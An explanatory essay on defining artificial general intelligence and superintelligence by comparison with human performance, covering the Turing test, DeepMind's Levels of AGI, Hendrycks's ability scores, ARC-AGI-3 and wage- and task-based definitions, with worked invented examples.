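# Defining artificial general intelligence and superintelligence by human performance and human time

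## What a definition by comparison with humans has to specify

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly the range of mental abilities that people have, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) means one that far exceeds those abilities. Neither term has an agreed definition. Most definitions compare the system with people, but they differ over which people, on what work and under what conditions, so a system can meet one definition and fail another. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, suggested that AGI had arrived or was imminent when it released its Astra model on September 3, 2026. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, pointed out that by some older definitions AGI had arrived several years earlier, and that by others AI systems still lacked essential faculties.

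### Origins of the terms

The British statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that such a machine could design even better machines, since designing machines is an intellectual activity. The term "superintelligence" has since replaced Good's term. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, say it usually means a machine much smarter than the smartest human, citing Nick Bostrom among others.

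The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about future wars. Gubrud used the term for systems that equal or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. The systems did not have to resemble the brain or be conscious, as long as they could replace people in jobs such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle.

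The phrase was later coined again independently. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that in "2002 or so" he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI and thought their working title, *Real AI*, was too provocative. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested *Artificial General Intelligence*. DeepMind's papers date this to 2001. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years afterwards.

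The word "general" distinguished artificial general intelligence from the AI of the day. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that researchers adopted the term out of frustration with projects such as the chess computer Deep Blue, which did one thing superbly. That distinction didn't require an exact threshold, because Deep Blue fell short of any that anyone might have set.

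### Operational definitions and the Turing test

An operational definition states what someone would have to observe for a term to apply. The idea goes back to the physicist Percy Bridgman, who held in 1927 that a concept means only the operations we use to measure it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) illustrates this with Bridgman's own example, length. We measure a table with a ruler, but the distance to the moon by timing a beam of light. Bridgman thought that these are, strictly, two concepts. Scientists may use one name for both as long as the two procedures give the same number wherever both can be used.

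Philosophers mostly rejected the strong form of this doctrine because, if a concept is nothing more than its measuring procedure, nobody can ask whether the procedure measures the right thing. Psychologists kept a milder version, in which an operational definition is a provisional tool and the concept keeps a wider meaning. The milder version is enough for AGI, since it lets one adopt a test and still doubt that passing it amounts to general intelligence.

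The best-known operational definition in AI is the Turing test. In *Computing machinery and intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game, because he thought it absurd to settle the question by surveying how people use the words. A man and a woman, both out of sight, type answers to an interrogator's questions, and the interrogator must say which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing's new question is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before.

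Turing's game already specifies several parts of a comparison with humans. The comparator (the person or group against whom the AI is judged) is a man playing the same role, the task is typed conversation, and the machine has to do as well as the man. When he first described the game, Turing did not specify the length of the conversation or the skill of the interrogator. Both matter, because a machine might pass in five minutes with a passer-by but fail in an hour with a specialist. The test also shows why validity remains an open question. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), observes that modern language models pass some versions of the test and that in practice it often reveals how easy people are to fool. The paper concludes that the test is insufficient as a criterion for AGI.

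### Six choices

Morris and colleagues reviewed nine earlier definitions. One of the plainest was a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, and they asked of it "what tasks?" and "which people?". Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, adds a third hidden parameter, the conditions of access and effort. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, is the strictest, arguing that the claim that a system is AGI is undefined rather than false until the claimant names a set of tasks, their weights, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. In practice a definition has to specify six things.

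A definition first has to specify which people the system is compared with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Morris and colleagues instead compare a system, at every level above the lowest, with adults who have the relevant skill, so that only fluent, literate English speakers count for English writing. These two baselines can be enormously different. On translating Hungarian, the median adult worldwide scores close to zero, while the median adult who knows Hungarian does rather well. The group of skilled adults also changes from task to task, and nobody is a median translator, programmer and tax adviser at once. A system that matched skilled adults on most cognitive tasks would therefore have a broader range of skills than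 any single person.

The definition must also specify the task distribution, meaning the set of tasks and the weight each one gets. Gubrud's definition used industrial and military tasks, while OpenAI's charter uses economically valuable work. Mitchell recounts that common definitions dropped physical tasks once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects, and that AGI came to cover what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

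A definition also has to specify how to combine the results. If task *i* has weight *w*ᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, and the system scores *s*ᵢ on it, the average is the sum of the products *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ. An average lets a high score on one task offset failure on another. Majumdar also gives a stricter rule, which uses the highest score that the system reaches on all but a share δ of the tasks, by weight. With δ close to zero this amounts to "all" tasks, and with δ just under one half it amounts to "most" tasks, which is the word Morris and colleagues use.

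It is hard to give people and machines equal resources. Majumdar's budget covers computing power, memory, the number of samples or episodes, elapsed time and the use of outside tools. Burnell and colleagues want people and AI systems to work from the same instructions, in the same response format and with the same tools. They also want to test an AI system together with any tools built into it, and they concede that this resembles concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. Tests of human abilities usually restrict such aids. The definition of high-level machine intelligence used in expert surveys also includes cost. It requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so a system that matched those workers at ten times their wages would fail it. Richard Ngo's "t-AGI" makes time the main variable by comparing a system with experts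 who have a fixed time t.

A definition has to state the required success rate because, as Burnell and colleagues note, the same generative AI system can produce wildly different results when it repeats the same task. The measured rate also depends heavily on how attempts are counted. A system that succeeds half the time has a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.5¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, but this is of little use unless the user can recognise the good attempt.

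Last, a definition has to say whether a test result is enough or the system must do the work in practice. Morris and colleagues argue that a system should only have to show that it could do the work, since laws, customs or safety worries may keep a capable system from being used. This seems right about ability, but it makes the definition rely heavily on tests. Mitchell warns that a machine that scores well on the bar exam cannot necessarily do what a person with the same score could do. A supervised trial on real work is a possible compromise, because it tests the system in practice without requiring an employer to have adopted it.

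### An invented example

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, attempt each of five office tasks 100 times. Typical adults, given an hour per attempt, succeed at each task 60 times out of 100.

| Task | System A | System B | Typical adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a report | 95 | 70 | 60 |
| Check a budget | 90 | 70 | 60 |
| Answer a complaint | 90 | 55 | 60 |
| Read a floor plan | 10 | 55 | 60 |
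| Reschedule a week of meetings | 5 | 55 | 60 |

Under the starting definition, a system is "human-level" if it beats typical adults on tasks that carry more than half the total weight, with all tasks weighted equally. A qualifies because it wins three of the five tasks, while B wins only two and does not qualify. Each row below changes only one choice from this definition.

| Definition | System A | System B |
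|---|---|---|
| Starting definition | Yes | No |
| Compare averages instead (A 58, B 61, adults 60) | No | Yes |
| Compare with newcomers to office work, who succeed 50 times | Yes | Yes |
| Give the floor plan double weight | No | No |
| Give the adults a week per attempt, so that they succeed 92 times | No | No |

Every possible pair of verdicts occurs, even though both systems' scores stay the same. Counting the floor plan twice gives A's three wins three sixths of the weight, which is exactly half, and A needs more than half.

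Aguilera Briones found the same sort of split when testing a real claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under definitions based on graded levels of capability, psychological test profiles or the efficiency of learning. It could not be judged under economic definitions, because evidence that AI was replacing workers was lacking. A single author chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the individual verdicts are much more open to dispute than the finding that the definitions disagree.

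### Jagged profiles

System A has what researchers call a jagged profile, meaning that it performs far above human level on some tasks and far below it on others. The word "jagged" comes from a 2023 field experiment with management consultants by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), AI substantially improved the consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. Ethan Mollick, one of the experimenters, writes in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* that the pattern is a poor match for human intuitions about difficulty, because AI is strong at very hard mathematics but still bad at relatively simple visual puzzles.

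This unevenness is why the definitions now disagree about when AGI arrives. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner argued in 2026 that if AI had progressed smoothly, say from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, the various definitions of AGI might all have been met at roughly the same time. "Most tasks" and "all tasks" would then be nearly interchangeable, since a system that surpassed people on one task would soon surpass them on the rest. When progress is uneven, AI can surpass people on the first task many years before the last. Toner points to serious people who declared AGI achieved in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still put it a decade or more away. In Bridgman's terms, the procedures no longer agree where they overlap, so there is no longer a practical reason to give them a single name. Toner would drop the term, while Morris and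 colleagues prefer to grade systems by level, which leaves room for several definitions.

Jaggedness also makes a verdict sensitive to the exact choice of tasks. Majumdar proves that arbitrarily small changes in the task distribution can make a system no longer count as AGI. How much this matters depends on the kind of change. Shifting 1% of the weight to other tasks moves an average of scores between 0 and 1 by at most 0.01, so it can change the verdict only for a system already within 0.01 of the threshold. Slightly rewording every task can have a much larger effect. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* notes that small changes in phrasing or formatting can flip a model's performance in ways that are difficult to predict, so a system with many such weak spots could pass a test as originally worded and fail most of it once reworded.

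### Three durations

Several definitions of AGI involve time, and three different durations have similar names. Human time is how long a specified kind of person takes to complete a task. Running time is how long the AI system takes. Unattended working time is how long the system works before a person has to intervene.

If an accountant needs eight hours to reconcile a set of accounts and an AI system does it in six minutes with nobody watching, the human time is eight hours, and the running time and the unattended time are both six minutes. Reporting that the system "worked alone for eight hours" confuses the human time with the unattended time. A system can also run for thirty hours without supervision and produce work that an intern could have done in a morning.

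Running time alone is a poor measure of ability. Burnell and colleagues treat response speed separately from their list of cognitive abilities because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They still want testers to measure it, since a system that fixes a software bug in one minute is likely to be much more useful than one that needs six hours. Running time is also ambiguous when a system is copied, because a hundred copies working in parallel for an hour use a hundred hours of machine time but finish in one hour. Gubrud wrote in 1997 that such machines would work without breaks or fatigue, and that their owners could copy them instead of educating each one for twenty years.

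Definitions do not always distinguish the three. METR's *AGI*, a 2025 briefing from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses the term for AI that can take over nearly all work other than physical labour and do it as well as an expert, including "complex, months-long projects". If the months measure how long a human would take, which is the natural reading, a system could finish such a project overnight and still qualify. If they measure how long the system works unattended, it would have to keep going for months. Even on the first reading, the length of a project depends on which human is used for comparison. A bug that takes the program's author ten minutes to fix may take a newcomer a day.

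## Definitions that compare AI with human cognitive abilities

Some definitions of AGI are based only on mental abilities, not on what a system's work is worth to an employer or how long it would take a person. Google DeepMind grades AI systems by the share of people they outperform. A group led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, scores them out of 100 on a list of abilities. The AI researcher François Chollet judges them by how efficiently they learn something new.

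### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues place every AI system on a grid of performance and generality. Performance is how well the system does a task compared with people, and generality is how wide a range of tasks it can do at that standard. A general system has to handle many kinds of non-physical task, including learning new skills, because its developers cannot prepare it in advance for everything people will ask of it.

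| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
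| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

A system at the 90th percentile of skilled translators does better than 90 in 100 of them. Level 4 was called "Virtuoso" in the first version, and a general system at level 5 would be an artificial superintelligence. High performance alone does not make a system general. AlphaFold, in the narrow column, predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins better than the world's top scientists, but that is its only task.

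A system's overall rating is the level it reaches on most tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that chatbots such as ChatGPT were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, so they rated the chatbots Emerging AGI. In the early 2026 essay *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd noted that the 2025 update of the Morris paper still listed Competent AGI as unachieved.

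The grid puts several rival definitions on one scale. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the leading chatbots already were AGI because they could handle so many topics and tasks. Morris and colleagues also require reliability, so they put this definition at Emerging. They put Shane Legg's early definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, at Competent. OpenAI's definition, which is based on economically valuable work, fits Exceptional better. Two people who agree about what a chatbot can do may therefore disagree about whether it is AGI only because they have different levels in mind.

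The grid doesn't specify which tasks a system must be tested on or what share it must pass, so it is not yet an operational definition. Morris and colleagues define the levels in terms of "most cognitive tasks", but they expect the share required in testing to be very high, though probably below 100%. A system that matched the median skilled adult on 60% of tasks would therefore be Competent AGI only on the looser reading. They also suggest that testers keep adding tasks, and that a system misses a level if testers find tasks that people can typically do and it cannot. Taken literally, that rule is even stricter, because a system with uneven abilities will nearly always fail at something that people find easy.

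### The well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists specific cognitive abilities, which the levels do not. It defines AGI as an AI at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by applying factor analysis to about a century of test results. Factor analysis groups tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities, and each of these into narrower ones. The paper uses ten of the broad abilities and gives each 10 points.

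| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain what happens to a glass bottle that falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around a few available flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
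| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Pick out the largest of several numbers quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each domain's ten points are divided among narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, induction is worth 4 points, deduction 2, working out what other people know or believe 2, planning 1, and adapting to feedback 1. GPT-5 scored 7, with half the points for induction, none for adapting to feedback, and full marks for the rest. A grader awards the points by hand, using a description of each task, some sample questions and the best tests available at the time, so two graders may reach different totals. Hendrycks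 and colleagues accept this because they think a fixed, automatic test usually fails to cover everything it is meant to measure.

The total measures how much of the list someone has mastered, not their percentile. A score of 100 means mastering everything on the list, which is more than a college degree implies. A well-educated deaf adult would lose many of the points for auditory processing and so would not meet the standard for AGI. Burnell and colleagues cite this definition among earlier efforts, which they criticize for lacking robust comparisons with human performance.

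Both models scored 0 for long-term memory storage, and a total can hide such a zero. For example, a hypothetical System C with 10 points in each of nine domains and 0 in long-term memory storage would total 90, as would a System D with 9 points in all ten domains. If a definition required at least 8 points in every domain, D would qualify and C would not. Raising C's memory score from 0 to 8 would increase its total only from 90 to 98, but C would then qualify. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly warn that a system with a score of 90% and no long-term memory would suffer from a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the scores for all ten domains along with the total.

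Their definition avoids the problem because it requires a score of 100, which a system can reach only with full marks in every domain. The weights don't affect this requirement either, since full marks everywhere add up to 100 whether memory counts for 10% or 50%. The problem arises with scores below 100, which readers are tempted to treat as a measure of how much progress remains. GPT-5's score would rise from 57 to 67 if it had perfect long-term memory storage, but also if it had perfect working memory, perfect hearing and no long-term memory storage.

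A rule that requires every ability is demanding for people too, even if the standard for each ability sounds average. Burnell and colleagues also divide cognition into ten faculties, though their list includes attention, social cognition and metacognition, which is the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking. They rank a system against a human sample in each faculty, and one profile they describe is above the median in all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one adult in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would have that profile. But people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that a single common factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in human test scores. If scores follow a normal distribution and every two faculties have a correlation of 0.5, the common factor accounts for 55%, and one adult in eleven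 is above the median in all ten faculties.

### Efficiency in learning new skills

Chollet argues, in Krakauer's summary, that benchmarks measure skill, which a developer can produce with enough training data without giving the system any general capacity to reason. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) proposes instead to measure how efficiently a system acquires skills. If one program reaches master strength at chess after a million games and another after a thousand, they are equally skilled, but the second counts as more intelligent because it learned far more efficiently.

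*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, applies this idea to AGI. A system qualifies if it can learn any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human. The foundation's earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, consist of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The foundation believes that developers' models have since trained on very large numbers of similar puzzles, whether or not the developers intended it. While solving one such puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's mapping of numbers to colours, although the prompt had mentioned neither the mapping nor the benchmark.

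ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with unfamiliar games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no explanation of the aim. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy one, and the later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. The designers avoid words, numbers and cultural symbols, so that players need only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. They want people and machines to start with similar knowledge so that comparing their learning speeds is meaningful.

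The benchmark measures efficiency by counting the moves that affect the game, but not reasoning, tool calls or retries inside the model. Under ARC Prize's published rules, a system that needs *a* actions on a level where the human baseline is *h* scores (*h*/*a*)². With a baseline of 10, a system scores 100% if it takes 10 actions, 25% if it takes 20 and 1% if it takes 100, so blind trial and error scores poorly. A system that beats the baseline can score at most 115% on a level. Later levels carry more weight, with level 5 counting five times as much as level 1. A system that completes only the first four levels of a five-level game can therefore score at most (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5), or 66.7%.

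The number of actions does not measure human time. A system can compute for an hour before its first move without lowering its score. A person who clicks around quickly to see what happens may finish sooner than a careful player but score lower.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes the study of 458 members of the public that produced the human baseline. Participants had one attempt at each game and received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the first-time players who completed it. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player's number of actions, but found this baseline so tight that a single unlucky early choice could dominate a player's score.

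When the foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people beat each one. On the 25 public games, participants succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, and 10 of the 12 people who played one game failed to beat it. The baseline for each level excludes people who gave up on it, so AI systems are compared with the median performer among those who succeeded, who may be a different person on every level. A forum commenter, momom2, argues that such rules guarantee people a high score, penalize any system that falls short of it and prevent the measurement of superhuman play. This criticism has some merit, since a typical participant would score well below 100% under the same rules. But the baseline cannot explain the whole gap between people and AI. Leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026, and when the foundation moved to the median player and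 raised the cap on each level from 100% to 115%, scores rose by only about half a percentage point.

### Minimal AGI and the 1911 test

Definitions of AGI based on cognitive ability can differ in how much ability they require. Legg describes a scale that includes minimal AGI and full AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI covers the entire range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, so the choice between them matters to any forecast.

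Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, sets the stricter standard, requiring a system to have the full range of human cognitive abilities. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein Test". Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

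This test is attractive because the system could not have memorised the answer. To ensure that, developers would have to exclude every later text from the training data, including modern introductions and footnotes to old books. They would then have far less text to train on than usual. The system would also start with some of Einstein's own clues, since he had already published the principle linking gravity and acceleration in 1907.

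The test also has a more basic weakness as a definition. Almost every human would fail it, so a system's failure doesn't show whether it is a minimal AGI. Passing would be extraordinary evidence of ability in physics, but a system with uneven abilities might derive general relativity and still forget a conversation from the day before. The test therefore works best as an addition to a broad set of tasks, where it would check for the rare achievements that full AGI includes but a test of typical adults leaves out.

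Legg, Hassabis and James Manyika direct the DeepMind Institute, a forum for essays on AGI that Google DeepMind launched in September 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that their opening essay requires an AGI to have every cognitive capability of the human brain. Legg also co-wrote *Levels of AGI*, whose Competent level requires a system only to match the median skilled adult on most tasks.

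### Which people set the standard

Majumdar objects that "human level" is a sociological comparison and cannot serve as a definition. People differ in education, culture and access to tools, and there is no agreed way to add up their abilities. They also fail at things that are trivial for machines, such as large-scale arithmetic, so matching people is not the same as being general. Similarly, a reader commenting on Todd's essay points out that an expert is far better at mathematics with pencil and paper than without, and better still with the program Mathematica, and that extra time also changes what a person can do.

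These are good arguments against the bare phrase "human level", but they are weaker against a definition that names a group of people and the conditions under which they work. "Taller than the median Danish adult in bare feet" is a precise standard even though Danes vary in height. One can still ask why that particular group matters. Todd answers that employers hire specialists, so outperforming a randomly chosen person at a specialist's job is not very interesting. Todd also argues that an AI with a narrower range than people remains a tool, while one with almost the full range of human abilities could act independently and would be more like an addition to the workforce. That is a reason to pay attention to the range of tasks people can do, but not a reason to choose the 50th percentile over the 40th.

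Tools that contain AI pose a harder problem. Morris and colleagues leave open whether people in the baseline may use them, and suggest that the answer should depend on the task. For a self-driving car, they think the informative comparison is with a driver who has modern driver-assistance technology. But if programmers in the baseline may use the latest coding model, that model has to outperform people who are using it, and the standard rises with every release. A definition can prevent this by allowing only tools that were available on a stated date, but the comparison then reflects how people work less and less over time.

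### Dependence on the choice of tasks

Majumdar defines AGI by nine requirements, including breadth, transfer of learning between tasks and accurate confidence in one's own answers, and applies them to a stated distribution of tasks. The paper's theorems are meant to show that whether a system counts as AGI always depends on that distribution, but they establish less than the paper's summary suggests.

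Majumdar proves that the same system can be AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another by putting all the weight first on a task the system does well, and then on one it does worse. The proof does not show that two reasonable, broad sets of tasks would lead to different conclusions, since nobody proposes to define general intelligence by a single task.

Majumdar's result about arbitrarily small changes in the distribution also depends on the assumptions that the system fails at least one possible task and that the change moves more weight than the definition's tolerance for failure. For example, a definition might tolerate failure on 5% of tasks by weight. If the tasks a system fails currently have no weight, a critic has to move more than 5% of the weight onto one of them to disqualify the system. If they already have 3% of the weight, moving about 2.1% is enough, because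 0.979 × 3% + 2.1% is just over 5%. As with an average score, arbitrarily small changes can disqualify only a system that is already at the limit.

Another of the theorems suggests a way to avoid weights. For a finite list of tasks, the lowest average a system can get under any weighting equals its score on its worst task. A system that passes every task therefore passes under every weighting, just as full marks in all ten of Hendrycks's domains add up to 100 whatever the weights. Majumdar rejects worst-case definitions of this kind because adding a single task, chosen to make the system fail, can change the result. A definition that requires success on all tasks rather than most therefore doesn't need weights, but its list of tasks must be chosen very carefully.

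Majumdar's last argument is that no computable procedure can certify AGI. It relies on Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can always decide correctly from a program's code whether its behaviour has a given property, if some programs have the property and others lack it. Requiring a correct answer for every possible program is a very high standard for certification. With a finite list of tasks and a limit on running time, testers can run the system and see what it does.

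The choice of tasks matters more in practice than their exact weights. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version of the ARC benchmark as "easy for humans, hard for AI", and the foundation drops or revises games that people find too difficult. This selection favours humans as heavily as a test of case law, organic chemistry and Hungarian grammar would favour machines. A low score on ARC-AGI-3 therefore cannot show that a system is below human level overall. It does count against AGI under Chollet's definition, which requires a system to acquire any skill that a human can, so one clear gap is enough to fail it.

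### Human tests applied to machines

Krakauer points out that since Charles Spearman's work in 1904, "general intelligence" in psychology has meant a correlation between abilities, not simply a large number of them. For example, a test of how well someone repeats a string of digits is useful because, among people, the score correlates with other abilities. A test designed for people may therefore be misleading for a machine whose abilities correlate differently.

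Krakauer looked for such correlations in the published benchmark scores of AI models. Across five benchmarks and 19 models, a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation, a much larger share than in people. Part of this may only reflect that later models are better at everything and that models train on overlapping text. On a set of four benchmarks, the factor's share was 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% among those released from September 2024, when developers began to produce specialised reasoning models. The later group contains only four models, so the drop is only suggestive. If it is real, a high score in mathematics is now weaker evidence of a model's other abilities than it used to be.

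Morris and colleagues warned that psychological tests might not be valid for computers and wanted researchers to check their validity first. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce the risk by testing many narrow abilities separately, which leaves less to infer from any one score. They also advise testers to reword questions to catch models trained on the originals. Even a test with a narrow purpose can measure something else. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 made its games turn-based because they wanted to test reasoning and not perception, yet *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines the results. A person sees each frame as a picture, while a language model may receive it as a grid of numbers.

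Researchers also disagree about whether workarounds should count as abilities. Suppose a system recalls the previous day's conversation by reading notes it saved to a file. Hendrycks and colleagues describe similar arrangements as "capability contortions", which use a strength to compensate for a weakness. Examples include using long context windows (the text a model can take in at once) in place of long-term memory, and search tools in place of reliable recall. They argue that long contexts fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, so for them the notes would count. Including such tools can make a large difference to a score. Todd expected GPT-5.4 to improve on GPT-5's score, especially for memory, when running inside software that lets it work as an agent.

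A longer test would settle much of this dispute. Testers could give the system a month of connected work and then set it tasks that depend on what it learned in the first week. The system would succeed if its notes were good enough and fail if they were not, so testers would not need a rule against notes, and it would matter little whether anyone called the notes memory.

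## Definitions by paid work, profit and automation

Some definitions of AGI use employment as the test. Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed an "employment test" in 2005 to replace the Turing test. The Foresight Institute quotes him as saying that to pass, "AI programs must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". Nilsson suggested measuring progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably.

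Paid work is an attractive basis for a definition because jobs existed before anyone wanted to measure AI with them, so no researcher picked them to favour people or machines. People also don't have to agree on what intelligence is, because employers already judge whether work is good enough to pay for.

Nilsson's employment test is very demanding. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, compares it with two other tests. In one, a robot must walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. In the other, it must enrol at a university, take classes and earn a degree. MIRI considers the employment test harder than the degree, which makes sense because a graduate has qualified in one subject, while the employment test covers surgeons, plumbers and primary school teachers. The Foresight Institute treats making coffee as a special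 case of Nilsson's test, so physical work counts, and a system that could do every office job perfectly but no physical work would fail.

Nilsson's fraction also depends on treating a job as a single unit. A system that can do 90% of the tasks in every job, but not the rest, cannot do any whole job, so its fraction is zero.

### The charter definition

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Others often reword this phrase in ways that change which systems qualify. Fortune (2025) paraphrased it as a system that can perform most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks at least as well as a human, which drops physical work and includes systems that only match humans. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), keeps "work" but also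 accepts performance "at or above human level", so a machine exactly as good as people at every job would meet its definition but not the charter's. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", without mentioning work or value.

The word "most" is ambiguous without a unit, such as tasks, hours or pay. In an invented economy, people work 1,000 hours a week on 100 kinds of task and earn a total of $33,000. An AI system outperforms them at 60 of these tasks, the badly paid ones.

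| | Tasks the system does better | Tasks people do better | System's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Hours a week | 450 | 550 | 45% |
| Hourly wage | $22 | $42 | |
| Wages a week | $9,900 | $23,100 | 30% |

The system outperforms people at 60% of tasks, but those tasks take up less than half of working hours and earn 30% of wages. The phrase "economically valuable" suggests measuring work by wages, in which case the system should not count as AGI. But the charter doesn't specify that measure, so a company that wanted to announce AGI could truthfully report the 60% figure.

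Counting tasks is also the easiest method to distort, because somebody has to decide where one task ends and the next begins. If the compilers of the list split each of the 40 remaining tasks in two, the system does 60 tasks out of 140, or 43%, with no change in its abilities or in anyone's work. Researchers who count tasks therefore usually rely on an official catalogue. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, derived more than 3,000 tasks from a US Department of Labor catalogue and collected over 17,000 evaluations of AI output from workers in the relevant jobs. They tested whether AI abilities surge abruptly on small groups of tasks or rise more evenly across many, and found little evidence of surges. They included only text-based tasks, so even a perfect score would not show how much of the economy's work a system could do.

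Wages have a different weakness as a measure because automation changes them. Suppose a second system outperforms people at the 40 well-paid tasks, which carry 70% of wages, so it clearly passes if wages are the measure. Its owner then offers the same work for $2 per hour of human labour replaced. Spending on those tasks falls from $23,100 to $1,100 a week, and total spending on all the work falls to $11,000. The system now does 10% of the economically valuable work at current prices, although it does the same work as before. Customers would have to buy more than nine times as much of the cheaper work to bring its share back above half. Under a definition that uses each year's prices, a system can stop qualifying as AGI because people adopted it and prices fell.

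Statisticians who compile price indices face a similar problem, and one of their solutions is to fix a base year. A definition of AGI could use the wages and tasks of 2018, when OpenAI wrote the charter. The base year can't stay fixed for long, though. In pre-industrial societies most people farmed, and machinery, fertilisers and better crops have since replaced most of that labour. By the standards of 1750, most economically valuable work was automated long before anyone built a computer, and people moved to jobs that a list made in 1750 would not have included. A base year from a decade or two ago avoids most of the distortion from falling prices and still describes work that people recognise.

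Measuring work by wages also leaves out unpaid work. Caring for a parent at home adds nothing to the total, even though a paid carer's wages for the same tasks would count. A system could therefore meet the charter definition without being any use in the home.

### Able to do the work, or doing it

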